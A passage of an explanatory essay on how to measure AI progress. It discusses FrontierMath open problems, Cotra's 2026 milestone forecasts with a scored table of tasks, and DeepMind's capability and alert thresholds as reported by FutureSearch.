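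Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems combines milestones and benchmarks in another way. It contains problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and a program can check any proposed solution. Each problem is a milestone, but testers can give the whole set to every new model, as they would with a benchmark. The set satisfies most of Newman's criteria, since the problems are precise and nobody can pass one just by impressing a judge. But a solution may have little economic effect, and the format excludes questions whose answers a program can't check.

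Epoch AI accepts that a simple percentage may not suit the problem set and says that each problem is a valuable case study. A model that solved two of 20 problems would score 10%, whether they were minor puzzles or the two most important. For work that no program can check, Epoch AI suggests using contests and journals in which people already judge one another. An AI could try to win a short-story competition or publish an article in a law review. This would give Newman's milestone of a good novel a more credible judge, although winning a prize also depends on who else enters.

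Cotra added dates and probabilities. In January 2026, she chose two tasks in each of five fields. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the first task in each pair by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the second. She scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
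| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at a new card game | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not met |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably met | Make an excellent story game | Not met |
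| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The probabilities do allow some comparison between fields, because they put a party and an olympiad problem on the same scale in January. They imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two, probably a third and arguably a fourth, and Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

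That figure compares progress with one person's expectations, so a more optimistic forecaster could have judged the same achievements late. Tasks that Cotra gave the same probability also turned out quite differently. AI had decisively solved the olympiad problem by July, while success at the party task was still in doubt. Cotra thinks she set the two video thresholds too close together, since making any coherent scene may be most of the difficulty of making a good ten-minute film. She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, so the results may exaggerate how fast it is improving at ordinary work.

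### Decisions that need no comparison

Defenders of milestones can accept all this and still say that many decisions don't require comparing milestones. Google DeepMind, for example, defines "critical capability levels", levels of ability that it thinks could cause serious harm without stronger safeguards. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the two levels for machine-learning research as "not reached". If a later model reaches one, DeepMind can act without knowing whether automating AI research is a bigger step than solving Navier–Stokes.

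This is a good reply, but it depends on the wording of each milestone. FutureSearch gave another research milestone a probability of 43%, largely because it was unclear whether what a company had announced counted as "autonomous". A company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard has a reason to interpret such words narrowly.

A result of "not reached" also gives no warning, since it applies both to a model nowhere near the threshold and to one that will pass it after another month of training. Google DeepMind therefore also uses alert thresholds. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated that Google DeepMind's models were still well short of the alert thresholds for machine-learning research. Judging how far a model is from a threshold requires some graded measurement, but only of progress towards one ability, so nobody has to put different abilities on the same scale.

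Some decisions require choosing between milestones. A government with money for only one new programme might have to choose whether to prepare first for AI that can find security flaws or AI that can replace office workers. It can decide based on how much harm each could do and how soon, without knowing which milestone requires more capability.
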